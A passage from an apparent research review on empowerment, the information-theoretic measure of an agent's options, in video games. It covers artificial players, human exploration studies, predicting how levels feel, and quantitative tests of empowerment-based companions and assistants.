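The first test resembled Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. A box blocked a doorway, and the program could keep two of the 256 possible four-step sequences. With m = 3, about 95 per cent of the sequences it kept either pushed the box to one side of the doorway or pushed it through. Anthony and colleagues thought that most people would also start by moving the box out of the way.

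With m = 5, however, 93 per cent of the selected sequences left the box where it was and the player standing next to it. A person who wanted to go through the door would have pushed the box. Staying next to the box scored higher because the player could still push it either way, and so could reach 38 different states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the doorway.

A harder level had three boxes in awkward corners. Of 268 million possible 14-step sequences, only 13 fully retrieved a box. The program kept four sequences per run. Although nobody had programmed it to retrieve boxes, in 35 of 100 runs those four sequences included a way to retrieve each of the three.

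The second game was a version of Pac-Man with three ghosts and no pills to collect, so the player could only try to survive. Without the second stretch (m = 0), the player survived no longer when n rose from 1 to 4, because it didn't distinguish between reaching a safe place and reaching one where it was caught. It survived longer with even one step in the second stretch, and longer still with each further step. But it also moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was right behind it, because a ghost in that position is completely predictable. Anthony and colleagues acknowledged that human players probably wouldn't find this intuitive.

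### An empowerment-maximising player model

In an appendix, Anthony and colleagues suggested that a program without a better model of the other players could treat them as empowerment maximisers with a short lookahead. Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed much the same for their NPC. The NPC had a drive to survive, but its model of the player did not include one.

They did not give a formula. A simple one would make an action more probable the more empowerment it leads to:

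p(a) is proportional to 2^(β · E[state after a])

Here β measures how consistently the player seeks options. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if it is very large, the player always takes the best one.

Suppose the player stands in a dead end worth 1 bit, and the only way out leads to a corridor cell worth 1.58 bits. If all five actions are equally likely, the player has a 20 per cent chance of leaving. The chance rises to 27 per cent with β = 1, 56 per cent with β = 4 and 86 per cent with β = 8. The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on β. The obvious way to choose β is to fit it to recordings of people playing, but the companion was supposed to work in new games without such data.

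The calculation is also circular because the player's empowerment depends on what the NPC will do, which depends on what the NPC expects the player to do. The program could avoid this by predicting the player's actions as if the NPC stayed still, but the prediction would lose some accuracy.

The model's predictions are worse when a player has to give up options to win. In the dungeon game, stepping on the goal tile ends the game, after which no action has any effect. A player next to the goal can still win, walk away or fight, so an empowerment maximiser would stay there, much as the artificial player stayed next to its box. A companion using this model would predict that the player turns back one step from the goal, and an opponent using it would have little reason to block the way. The model would also predict that players hoard scarce ammunition. Raising β would only increase the probability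 that the program assigns to these wrong predictions.

The companion would still need its trust rule if the program used this model. If the companion blocks the only way out of a corridor, the player gains options by shooting it, so the program might predict that the player will do so.

Guckelsberger and colleagues expected that inferring the player's goals explicitly would work even better. A program could combine the two approaches by starting with the empowerment model and shifting towards a particular goal as the player's moves reveal it. The dog in CAPIR updated its beliefs about the shepherd's target in this way, but its designers had to list the possible targets in advance.

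### What the human evidence would have to show

Whether people play like this is a question for experiments, and a positive answer could mean three different things:

- **Empowerment fits choices on average.** This could be enough for a designer who wants to know how thousands of players will spread out through a level.
- **It predicts what an individual will do next.** A companion needs this, because it plays with one person at a time.
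- **It causes the choice.** People would then choose something because it opens up further options. This matters when a game changes, since a pattern that has some other cause may disappear along with that cause.

### 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*

The largest body of evidence comes from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players combine elements to create new ones. They start with water, fire, earth and air. Fire and earth make lava, and players can create a human after many more steps. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Nobody is paid or scored for playing.

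*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 people tried during three weeks in June 2019. On average, a player made 158 attempts and ended up with 51 elements.

In this study, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements that it can produce in one combination with anything else in the game, including elements that the player may not have found yet. This measure is a count rather than a channel capacity. "Human" can produce 83 elements, while "alien" can produce only one.

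Players don't know these numbers, so Brändle and colleagues approximated what people might guess from the meanings of the words. They trained one neural network to predict whether a combination works and another to predict what it produces. The value of a combination is then:

value = P(it works) × Σ P(result is i) × empowerment of i

For instance, suppose a combination has a 50 per cent chance of working and, if it works, a 60 per cent chance of producing "human" and a 40 per cent chance of producing "alien". Its value is 0.5 × (0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 1), or about 25.

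The three main rival explanations were that players might be exploring elements they had rarely used (uncertainty), reusing elements they had just used (recency), or picking combinations that seemed likely to work (success). To compare them, Brändle and colleagues paired each combination a player chose with a random one the same player could have tried, and used regression to see which values distinguished the two.

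Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22. The last column of the table converts each empowerment coefficient into a probability. It shows how often the player's real choice would be the combination that is one unit better on the regression's scale, if the two were otherwise equal:

| Comparison | Empowerment coefficient | Real choice is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty also included | 0.38 | 59% |
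| Uncertainty and recency also included | 0.40 | 60% |
| Predicted success also included | 0.12 | 53% |
| Both combinations work, or both fail | 0.08 | 52% |
| The same, with recency also included | 0.06 | 51% |

The drop in the last three rows matters because a combination that fails can't open up anything, so the original measure partly reflects whether players can tell what will work. Once the analysis accounts for success, the remaining effect is small, although with millions of choices it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rows use somewhat different versions of the measure, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

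Other behaviour suggests that players care about more than immediate success. They were more likely to use a new element straight away if it could lead to many others. They were also more likely to continue playing after discovering such elements, whereas recent success by itself made them more likely to stop. Brändle and colleagues thought players might like to "end on a high".

This is good evidence that empowerment fits players' choices on average, but much weaker evidence that it could predict an individual's next move. The regression compared two combinations at a time, while a player with 51 elements has 1,326 to choose from. Recency also had a coefficient of 1.76, far larger than empowerment's. Part of this effect arose because elements from a failed attempt stay in the play area, but it persisted in a version without a play area. A program guessing a player's next attempt might do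 best to start with the elements the player has just used.

The study also included an experiment on the role of meaning. It compared a simpler version of the game, *Tiny Alchemy*, with *Tiny Pixels*, a copy that had the same rules but scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Froint". About 100 people played each. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in *Tiny Alchemy* and −0.05 in *Tiny Pixels*, so the preference for empowering combinations vanished, while the effect of uncertainty stayed at 0.09.

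The experiment shows that people need to know what things are before they can seek out the empowering ones. It doesn't isolate the motive, because the scrambling also made it harder to guess which combinations would work. These players also earned ten cents for each new element, so choosing elements that lead to many others was a sensible way to make money.

An NPC's forward model is more like the complete list of combinations than a player's guesses, so the NPC may predict that a player will head for a lever whose purpose the player doesn't know. A better player model would keep a separate set of rules that the player probably believes, based on what the player has had a chance to learn, and compute empowerment from those.

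*Little Alchemy 2* also favours the hypothesis, since created elements stay in the inventory and the player never loses an option by progressing. The data therefore can't show what people do when they have to give something up. They also don't rule out that players pursue goals of their own. Brändle and colleagues noted that someone trying to make a solar cell would take a different path from someone trying to make chicken soup, and left this for later research.

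### Adults, children and agents in an open world

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used channel capacity itself to study play in Crafter, the simplified *Minecraft*-like game, where death resets the world and empties the inventory. The participants, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, had never seen the game before and played for up to 20 minutes without any stated objective or score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300.

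The researchers measured success mainly by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and also by how much of the map a player visited. They then calculated three quantities for each player:

- Entropy is higher when a player spends time in many different states.
- Information gain is higher when a player tries actions that are new in a given state, with less credit for each repetition.
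- Empowerment is the one-step channel capacity of each state, estimated from what the player had seen actions do there and added up over all states.

In adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain were all correlated with achievement-based scores. In children, only entropy and empowerment were. Lidayan and colleagues suggested that children try many actions that have no effect, which raises information gain without leading to achievements. An earlier version of the paper, by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), had reported no link with information gain for people in general. The final result for adults makes empowerment look less special, because the other two candidate motives also correlated with their success.

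The comparison with artificial agents also shows that higher empowerment doesn't always bring more success. The researchers trained agents for a million steps each, rewarding them for entropy, information gain or the achievements themselves. The agents rewarded for information gain reached higher empowerment than the children, but they did about as well on achievements and visited less of the map.

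Another reason for caution about the correlations is that the measure adds up empowerment over all states, so it grows as a player discovers more situations in which actions have reliable effects. Making a pickaxe counts as an achievement and also leads to new situations like these, so a player who wanted a pickaxe for its own sake would score as well as one who wanted more options. The total also describes a whole session and doesn't compare the action a player took with the ones they rejected. It therefore can't show that empowerment predicts or causes individual choices, although Lidayan and colleagues wrote that human performance "appeared to be driven by empowerment".

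Another possible explanation is that explicit goals guide play. Some players talked to themselves in the recordings, and among the ten children who said enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often, such as "I need meat!", also reached more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Ten children is a small sample, and good players may just talk more about their plans. But if explicit goals do guide play, a program that detects them in speech or infers them could predict a player's actions better than one that only counts options.

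### Empowerment among other motives in simulated playtesting

Predicting average behaviour is more useful in simulated playtesting, where programs play a new level many times before people do. Such programs can test whether a level is winnable, but they also need something like human motives to predict where people will go and what they will try.

Roohi, Takatalo and colleagues (2018), in *Review of Intrinsic Motivation in Simulation-based Game Testing*, compared the motives that researchers had tried in artificial players. They started from psychological research on competence, autonomy, relations with others and curiosity. Curiosity was the most common motive. They linked empowerment to both competence and autonomy. They found few attempts to model social motives and none to model immersion. Most of the studies used small games such as two-dimensional mazes, and rarely did more than show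 that different settings produced different behaviour. They called for tests against data from real players.

Curiosity and empowerment lead to different predictions. Suppose a side room contains a machine whose lights flicker at random. As *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) notes, curious agents are easily distracted by random events they can't control, so a curious tester might stay and watch the lights. An empowerment-driven tester would ignore them. But empowerment-driven agents often assume they already know how the world works, so this tester might also ignore an unfamiliar switch. Most people would probably glance at the lights and try the switch.

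The two later studies supply some of the human data that Roohi and colleagues had asked for, and they show that a tester with a single motive can mislead. Brändle and colleagues had several programs each play 1,000 games of *Little Alchemy 2*, with 200 attempts per game. The program driven by empowerment found more elements than people did because it had access to the true combinations. The one driven by uncertainty did only slightly better than random play and worse than people. In Crafter, the agents rewarded for entropy or information gain explored less than adults on every measure. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an agent on empowerment because it required too much computation, so their study doesn't show whether such an agent would have been a more realistic tester.

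A designer relying on these programs could therefore misjudge a game's difficulty in either direction. The empowerment player would make hidden combinations look easy to find, and the curious agents would make Crafter look harder than it is for adults. Brändle and colleagues thought people might use a mixture of strategies, which would fit with human results falling between those of the programs. If so, a realistic tester would need several motives, weighted using data from real players, and a human-like idea of what the game's objects are for.

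Language models have such ideas about objects, so they are another candidate. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four models 500 attempts each at *Little Alchemy 2*. OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for people and 35 for GPT-4o. Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did.

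These models are now several generations old. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a different task and found that they chose goals differently from people. Greater ability doesn't solve this problem, because a tester that finds four times as many elements as people do, as o1 did, will not show a designer where people get stuck.

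## Predicting how a level feels to players

An artificial tester can show a designer where players are likely to go in a new level, but not whether they'll find it tense, dull or frustrating. In 2017, Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed predicting this from the empowerment of the states a player passes through. The program measures how much empowerment the level offers along the artificial player's path, whether or not that player seeks it.

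Guckelsberger and colleagues were thinking of levels generated by software. A game that builds levels while people play may have to evaluate many candidates before anyone sees them, and it can't give each one to volunteers with a questionnaire. A developer could instead train a model once on players' ratings, or write down by hand which features make a level hard, such as wide gaps. The researchers objected that both approaches are likely to fail when the game changes. A new power-up in a shooter may transform how a battle feels, but a model trained before its introduction doesn't account for it, and designers can't foresee every way the parts of a game will combine. A program can recalculate empowerment under the new rules.

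### From a playthrough to a number

The method has three steps:

1. An artificial player runs through the level, and the program records the states that a person could plausibly reach.
2. The program computes the expected empowerment in each of these states.
3. It averages the values, and the average serves as the prediction.

Expected empowerment looks one action beyond the current state:

expected E(s) = Σ p(a|s) · Σ p(s′|s, a) · E(s′)

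Here p(a|s) is the probability that the player takes action a in state s, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and E(s′) is the ordinary empowerment of s′. A state therefore scores well if the player's likely next moves lead to states where the player still has options.

The first step excludes parts of the level that nobody visits from the average. It also makes the prediction depend on how closely the artificial player resembles a person, which is a weakness because simulated players and people behaved differently in *Little Alchemy 2* and Crafter.

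Average empowerment is measured in bits. To use it to predict how a level feels, researchers first have to find out which experiences go with high values and which with low ones. This was the purpose of the 2017 study.

### A runner with one button

The researchers built a game called *RoboRunner*, in which a robot drives from left to right through a space station at constant speed. The player has one button, which makes the robot jump over gaps in the floor and works only while the robot is on the ground. The game has no randomness and only one route.

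On the ground, the player can jump or drive on. These actions lead to different positions, so one-step empowerment is log2 2, or 1 bit. In mid-air, the jump button does nothing and only one outcome is possible, so empowerment is log2 1, or 0 bits. It is also 0 bits for a robot falling into a gap.

Plain empowerment would give every piece of floor the same value, including the last block before a chasm, but expected empowerment distinguishes between them. The values below assume that the player is as likely to jump as not, and that a jump counts as one action ending where the robot lands. These simplifications fit the published averages, which are close to 1 in levels with almost no gaps.

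| Robot's position | After driving on | After jumping | Expected empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a long platform | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.0 bits |
| Just before a gap that a jump would clear | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Slightly earlier, where a jump would end in the gap | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Where either choice ends in a gap | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If a level has no hopeless positions, its average depends only on how often one of the two choices is fatal. The measure of influence is therefore close to a measure of danger in this game. An average of 0.85 means that one choice is fatal at 30 per cent of the positions, and an average of 0.65 means that one is fatal at 70 per cent.

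### Eight players thinking aloud

Guckelsberger and colleagues made the levels with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied candidate levels and kept those whose average was closest to a chosen target. They used the artificial player to check that each level was playable. It couldn't jump from the block it had just landed on, which stood in for human reaction time. The program left out the first and last five blocks of each level, where the player was always safe.

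Levels with averages below 0.65 had such short platforms and large gaps that they were almost unplayable. Those above 0.95 had hardly any gaps and no longer resembled a typical runner. The researchers therefore chose 0.65 for the low condition, 0.85 for the high condition and 0.75 for a tutorial. They generated two levels of each kind so that the results wouldn't depend on a single layout.

Eight people took part, most of them from master's and doctoral programmes in games. They played video games for an average of about 16 hours a month. Each participant started with a tutorial level and then played one low and one high level, in balanced order, continuing each until they finished it or had made five attempts. They thought aloud as they played and afterwards answered three questions: whether the levels differed, whether they felt different, and which one they had enjoyed more. The researchers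 transcribed the recordings, labelled the remarks and grouped them into themes.

Players consistently found the low-empowerment levels harder. They had to react quickly on short platforms, and judge distances and plan to get across the gaps. One player explained that jumping at the first opportunity could put the robot in a spot where the next jump was bound to end in a hole. The last row of the table shows this situation.

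Players also felt more involved in the low-empowerment levels. More than half had to concentrate harder there, and some spoke of being in "flow". Almost everyone described themselves as more passive in the high-empowerment levels, where long platforms left them waiting, although one player used such a stretch to try double jumps for fun. Most wanted to try again after failing. Some players became angry, tense or anxious, especially when they kept failing at the same spot, but most still preferred the low-empowerment levels.

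### Less influence or more difficulty

This preference seems to contradict the idea that people seek empowerment, but the experiment can't separate empowerment from difficulty. Lowering the average shortened the platforms and added gaps, so the levels required more jumps and punished more mistakes. Counting the gaps would probably have sorted the levels the same way. Empowerment's claimed advantage is that it would also work in games without gaps, but a study of one game can't test that.

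The results also don't show that less empowerment is always better. The researchers had already removed levels that were nearly impossible or nearly empty, and it's hard to imagine players preferring the nearly impossible ones. Enjoyment probably rises and then falls as average empowerment decreases, with a peak that depends on skill. These players were experienced, and beginners might have preferred the levels at 0.85. The study had too few conditions (two) to reveal such a curve and too few participants (eight) to estimate how common any reaction is. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledged that the effects might reverse in other games.

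There is some evidence that empowerment would predict how a level feels to players. "Empowerment as a Drive for Video Game Characters and a Model of Players" cites earlier research on manual control, in which interfaces that gave users less empowerment were associated with frustration. An unreliable control and a chasm can both lower empowerment, but a player can learn to jump a chasm. A single average of empowerment doesn't show why the player's influence is low.

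Averaging empowerment over a level also discards the order of events. A level with all its gaps at the end can have the same average as one with evenly spaced gaps, though the first would feel easy at first and then very hard. A player who falls at the first gap five times never sees most of the level that the average describes. For later studies, Guckelsberger and colleagues planned to keep the values in sequence, for instance by generating levels in which empowerment stays constant.

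### Competence, autonomy and having something to do

Guckelsberger and colleagues used self-determination theory, an influential psychological account of why people do things for their own sake, to explain their results. Two of the needs it describes are autonomy and competence. In a game, autonomy is how much choice players have over their actions and goals. Competence covers the need for challenge and for effectance, the feeling that one's actions have effects. The researchers related empowerment to autonomy because empowerment reflects which actions are available, and to competence through effectance. They suspected that changing empowerment affected challenge and absorption more indirectly.

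The runner game shows a difficulty with using empowerment to predict how a level feels. In the high-empowerment levels, the player could nearly always choose between jumping and driving on, but the choice usually made no difference to success. The measure treats two landing places as two outcomes even if the player doesn't care which one the robot reaches. Players with high empowerment could therefore feel that they had nothing to do. Higher empowerment could also both raise and lower players' sense of competence, because the levels that gave them more influence offered less challenge.

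A later paper, with Guckelsberger among its authors, separates what competence had lumped together. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, matched formal models from machine learning to four meanings of the term:

- **Effectance** is seeing that one's action has consequences, intended or not.
- **Skill use** is noticing an opportunity to use a skill, or that one is using it.
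- **Task performance** is doing well at something that requires a certain level of skill.
- **Capacity growth** is noticing that one's skills have become stronger or broader.

They placed methods based on empowerment under skill use. For effectance they chose a different model, which rewards an agent for how much change it actually causes and rewards it less in situations it has often seen. This is more precise than the 2017 account, because effectance requires an action and a visible result, while empowerment is the same whether or not the player acts. The player who tried double jumps on an empty stretch was producing effectance where empowerment was already high.

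The four meanings also show that the average omits learning. Almost all the runner players talked about it, for example about remembering where they had fallen. A player's fifth attempt may therefore feel quite different from the first, even though the level's average is the same.

### What players call empowerment

In everyday language, empowerment is a feeling, and researchers have asked players about it directly. *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, a survey reprinted in Vornhagen's doctoral thesis *Challenges in Conducting Theory-Informed Empirical Player Experience Research*, did not define empowerment for its 250 participants. It randomly assigned 110 of them to describe a game experience that made them feel empowered and 140 to describe one that made them feel disempowered. Participants then rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7.

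As one might expect, empowering experiences averaged higher for enjoyment (6.57) than disempowering ones (4.32), and the gaps for autonomy and competence were of similar size. But the disempowering experiences varied much more, and the reasons behind them differed. Vornhagen and three colleagues sorted the descriptions into seven themes, with some fitting two. The last column shows appreciation, a separate measure meant to capture the value of experiences that aren't fun in the usual sense.

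| Theme | Accounts | Of these, about feeling empowered | Enjoyment | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The joys of control | 37 | 37 | 6.61 | 4.63 |
| Heroic victory | 62 | 61 | 6.52 | 4.67 |
| Understanding the message | 20 | 7 | 6.48 | 6.22 |
| Seeing themselves in the game | 21 | 13 | 5.95 | 4.98 |
| Out of their hands | 94 | 1 | 4.23 | 3.59 |
| Sexist harassment | 8 | 0 | 3.62 | 2.71 |
| Being the worst | 36 | 0 | 3.58 | 3.00 |

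Empowerment, as formally defined, fits the first theme best. For example, one player of *Euro Truck Simulator 2* enjoyed being able to buy any truck and choose any cargo, which gives the player a large set of reachable outcomes. The measure would also reflect some of the complaints under "out of their hands", because teammates who do as they please add noise to the results of a player's actions.

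Heroic victories are harder to capture. Players described long struggles that ended in success, such as beating a boss in *Dark Souls* after dozens of deaths. Their influence may have been low for most of that time, so an average over the whole fight would mostly reflect the part they enjoyed least. The preference for hard levels in the runner may have a similar cause, although those struggles were shorter.

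The third theme contains the clearest cases of welcome disempowerment. Thirteen of its 20 accounts came from people who had been asked for a disempowering experience, yet it had the highest appreciation of any theme. A player of *Death Stranding* accepted being slow and encumbered because the difficulty of crossing the land was the point of the game. Another, captured by enemies in *Far Cry 5* with no way to resist, thought the helplessness suited the story. A program would compute low empowerment in both games, and the value would be the same for a player who found the restriction pointless.

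Other themes involve things the usual sensors don't cover. Some women felt empowered by strong female characters, but a character's appearance doesn't change her calculated empowerment if her abilities stay the same. Players who felt they were "the worst" often played games that others were winning with the same controls, but a forward model based on the rules gives experts and beginners the same options. Guckelsberger and colleagues noted that the model could include a player's own errors as noise, but this requires first measuring how often that player makes them.

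The survey collected memories of striking episodes, many from multiplayer games such as *League of Legends*, and nobody calculated empowerment in bits for any of them. It therefore shows that the feeling of empowerment has several sources, but it does not show how strongly that feeling correlates with the formal quantity.

Vahlo, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring game-based psychological empowerment and its motivational and wellbeing effects*, surveyed 2,594 people in Finland and Denmark using a questionnaire model from organisational psychology that divides the feeling of empowerment into meaning, competence, self-determination and impact. In the nationally representative samples, 29 per cent felt more empowered in games than in life generally. Empowerment in bits measures influence over outcomes, which impact and self-determination most resemble, and has no term for meaning. Yet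 meaning was the part that predicted several motives for playing, including immersion and challenge, as well as vitality in daily life.

### Flow as information about success

Another line of research changes the formula instead of looking for a feeling that fits it. Flow is the state of being immersed in what one is doing, which several runner players reported. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, took empowerment as one of their starting points and proposed that flow rises with

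I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E|M)

M is the state a person brings about to reach a goal, such as hitting or missing a target, and E is the outcome, such as winning a prize or not. The value is high when the outcome is uncertain beforehand and hitting or missing determines it. Unlike empowerment, this measure uses how often the person actually hits or misses instead of maximising over possible behaviour, and it counts only outcomes that matter to the person's goal.

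Melnikoff and colleagues tested it with a game in which people pressed the spacebar before a tile disappeared. A hit usually led to a ten-cent prize. The tile stayed for either 750 milliseconds, which made hitting it easy, or 250 milliseconds, which made it nearly impossible. This let the researchers control the hit rate while players thought they were just a little too slow. The researchers also varied how reliably a hit led to the prize.

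The two formulas give different predictions for this game. Suppose that a hit always wins the prize and a miss never does. For empowerment, the player's actions are pressing and not pressing, and the sensor reports the prize:

| Share of tiles that can be hit | I(M; E) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.62 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the button becomes more reliable, whereas I(M; E) peaks when hits and misses are equally common. In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 participants, flow increased with I(M; E) and, as the theory requires, with uncertainty about hitting the tile. Across all combinations of hit rate and reliability, the pattern of reported flow correlated at 0.88 with the predicted pattern.

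A third experiment, with about 240 people, tested the theory against several rivals. Players hit half the tiles, and every hit won the prize. A miss cost nothing in one version, always cost two cents in another, and cost two cents half the time in a third. The third version has 1.5 bits and the others 1 bit each. Flow was highest in the third version, although it was neither the most rewarding nor the most punishing. Neither felt control nor the match between skill and difficulty explained the result. In a fourth experiment, the relation held for people who played the tile game but not for those who only watched.

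The last experiment compared rock, paper, scissors (1.58 bits) with a game of guessing odds or evens (1 bit), and 397 people found the first more absorbing. This experiment doesn't distinguish the theory from empowerment as clearly. The computer chose at random, so players had no influence over whether they won, and their empowerment is zero in both games if the sensor registers only the result. If it also registers the hands shown, empowerment is 1.58 bits and 1 bit, the same as I(M; E).

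These experiments are much larger than the runner study, and they offer a plausible explanation for its results. The outcome of a jump gives the player a lot of information if the jump might fail and decides the attempt, but none if it always succeeds. On this account, the low-empowerment levels were absorbing because success was in doubt, and they wouldn't absorb a player who always fell or never did. This is a conjecture, since nobody computed I(M; E) for the runner. The theory is also hard to apply to a game with many goals, because M and E depend on how each player thinks about the task. Flow also differs from enjoyment, for which the results were less consistent. In the second experiment, people preferred to replay the game with the higher I(M; E), but their enjoyment ratings didn't differ significantly.

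### Tests still to be made and newer predictors

Guckelsberger and colleagues planned to follow their work on the runner with a quantitative study across several genres. They would use recordings of human play instead of the artificial player and compare the averages with players' ratings. In 2018, Salge and colleagues still described the evidence as preliminary. In 2025, Lintunen and colleagues wrote that the formal models of competence, including those related to empowerment, needed testing in both people and machines.

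Other researchers have begun to replace the human tester with large pre-trained models. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes an agent that sees the same images as a player and uses the same controls. The system judges whether a game supports mastery by measuring how much the agent improves from one episode to the next. This accounts for capacity growth, which a fixed average over a level can't measure. *PREFER* (2026) uses language models both to play games and to evaluate the experience, some of which judge in the role of a particular kind of player.

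These systems draw on knowledge about people that empowerment lacks, but they also need to be checked against people. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a test in which three models that process images and text predicted players' engagement in nine first-person shooters. The models did poorly without examples and needed a baseline for each game. The 2017 method was meant to remove this dependence on human data from each game.

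To test whether empowerment is a better predictor than difficulty of how a level feels, a study would have to vary empowerment while holding difficulty constant. In a runner game, for example, one level could have a single route and another several, with the gaps adjusted until players fail equally often in both. If players rated the two levels differently, the number of options would matter independently of difficulty. If they didn't, a designer could count how often players fall instead of computing empowerment.

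## Measuring whether the player is helped

The runner game held players' attention best where it left them few options, so a companion that gives a player more options doesn't necessarily help the player. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare how well players do with and without the companion. Most of the evidence in earlier sections came from watching what a character did in a few scenes. Counting results over many games is harder, and those results have been less favorable for the companion than for the opponent.

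### What a fair test needs

A companion's success in helping the player has to be measured by something the companion doesn't use in its own calculations. If a study measured the player's empowerment, a companion built to maximise it would score well almost by definition. Points, levels won or time to the exit are better measures, because coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM) contains no term for any of them.

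The choice of comparison matters just as much. These invented scores show how one comparison can mislead:

| Character beside the player | Player's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Idle NPC | 10 |
| NPC that acts at random | 7 |
| NPC that maximises only its own empowerment | 8 |
| CEM companion | 8 |

The player would be better off if the companion stood still. A study that included only the random NPC would miss this, because the companion scores a point more than the random NPC, which scores badly only because it gets in the way. The egocentric NPC does as well as the companion, so the player and transfer terms have added nothing. Even the idle NPC is worth a point here compared with no NPC. This could happen in the 2016 dungeon, where enemies attack the nearest character and a motionless companion would draw some of their fire.

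The maps and rules should vary, and they should differ from those the designer used to choose the weights. Each kind of NPC should play the same maps, because maps differ in difficulty. Reporting results separately for each kind of map is also useful. Suppose a companion helps on only one map in ten, where it raises the player's chance of winning from 20 to 60 per cent. The average gain over all the maps is 4 percentage points, which a small study would probably miss.

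Researchers can run thousands of games with automated players, and a program that plays for points has a clear goal. But people may use a companion's help differently, or not notice it, so a test with automated players can't replace one with people.

### 39,240 games with a tree-search player

The closest study to this design is the Aalto University master's thesis *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*. It reports 39,240 runs of a test game built for the thesis, played on 120 maps with varying rules. Monte Carlo tree search controlled the player, and the NPC used CEM with one of three settings. The thesis compared the player's final scores and examined what both characters did.

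The player scored fewer points with the weights that the author expected to produce antagonistic behaviour than with an NPC that acted at random. Supportive behaviour did not emerge. The weights also affected how often the player and the NPC chose each of their actions.

The antagonistic result is the best quantitative evidence so far that the coupled rule can do what its designers intended. In the 2018 scenarios, an opponent restricted a player whom the experimenters controlled, whereas here the player was a program trying to score. However, with so many runs, even a slight loss of points could be clearly detectable, so the number of runs doesn't indicate how large the effect was.

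The missing support is harder to interpret. It counts against the expectation that a positive weight on the player's empowerment is enough to make an NPC useful in an ordinary level. It doesn't contradict the 2016 scenarios, since their emergencies may be rare on ordinary maps. A random NPC also isn't a neutral comparison. The companion did badly if the random NPC it couldn't beat often blocked the player, but less badly if that NPC mostly wandered elsewhere and was nearly as harmless as an idle one. One test game also can't establish that a CEM companion never helps.

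### Why hindering may be easier than helping

The thesis uses observations of individual runs to look for explanations. The explanations given here are inferred from how the rule works and are not findings of the thesis.

An opponent can stop a player from reaching a goal without knowing what the goal is. Suppose a level has 1,000 distinguishable states, of which the player can currently reach 16, for an empowerment of 4 bits. One of the 16 is the goal. An opponent that cuts the player down to a single state, chosen without regard to the goal, removes the goal 15 times out of 16. Now suppose the goal is one of the other 984 states. A companion that doubles the player's reach to 32 states, again without regard to the goal, includes the goal in 16 of 984 cases, or 1.6 per cent. The companion's odds are better in real levels, where a door that leads to many new places is also quite likely to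 lead to the exit. But this depends on the designer having built the level that way, and the opponent can block the player without it.

It can also be easier to block a player's route than to open it. If the route requires a key, a bridge and an open door, an opponent can block it by taking away any one of them, but a companion can open it only by supplying everything that is missing.

A companion also needs the player's cooperation. Opening a door helps only if the player goes through it, whereas a blocked corridor stays blocked whatever the player intends. A tree-search player might ignore the door if the points behind it are too far away for its simulations to reach.

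Finally, there may have been little room for improvement. If the tree-search player already collected most of the available points, a companion could add few, though an opponent could still take many away. A researcher could check this fairly easily by including maps that the player can't finish alone, for instance because someone has to stand on a switch while someone else walks through a gate. If the companion still didn't help on those maps, a lack of room for improvement wouldn't be the reason.

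### Simulated people who need a path cleared

Helpers with simpler motives than CEM have done better. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) dropped the terms for transfer and for the helper's own empowerment. In its first experiment, a simulated person on a grid heads straight for a goal, but blocks they can't move are in the way. The assistant can push a block into any free neighbouring cell. It observes the blocks and the person, but not the goal.

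The program estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that tried to infer the goal from the person's moves. They tested the inference with two candidate goals that included the right one, with two wrong candidates, and with every cell as a candidate. They also ran an "oracle" as an upper limit. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. Each result comes from 100 trials, and the average number of steps covers only the successful ones:

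| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers goal, right one among two | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal, both candidates wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Cheaper stand-in for empowerment | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

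Inference works best when the list of goals is short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes pushes a block onto the goal. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, so both are stuck. The empowerment assistant can't infer the wrong goal because it doesn't infer one, but the person takes longer to arrive, two and a half times as long as with the oracle in the centre.

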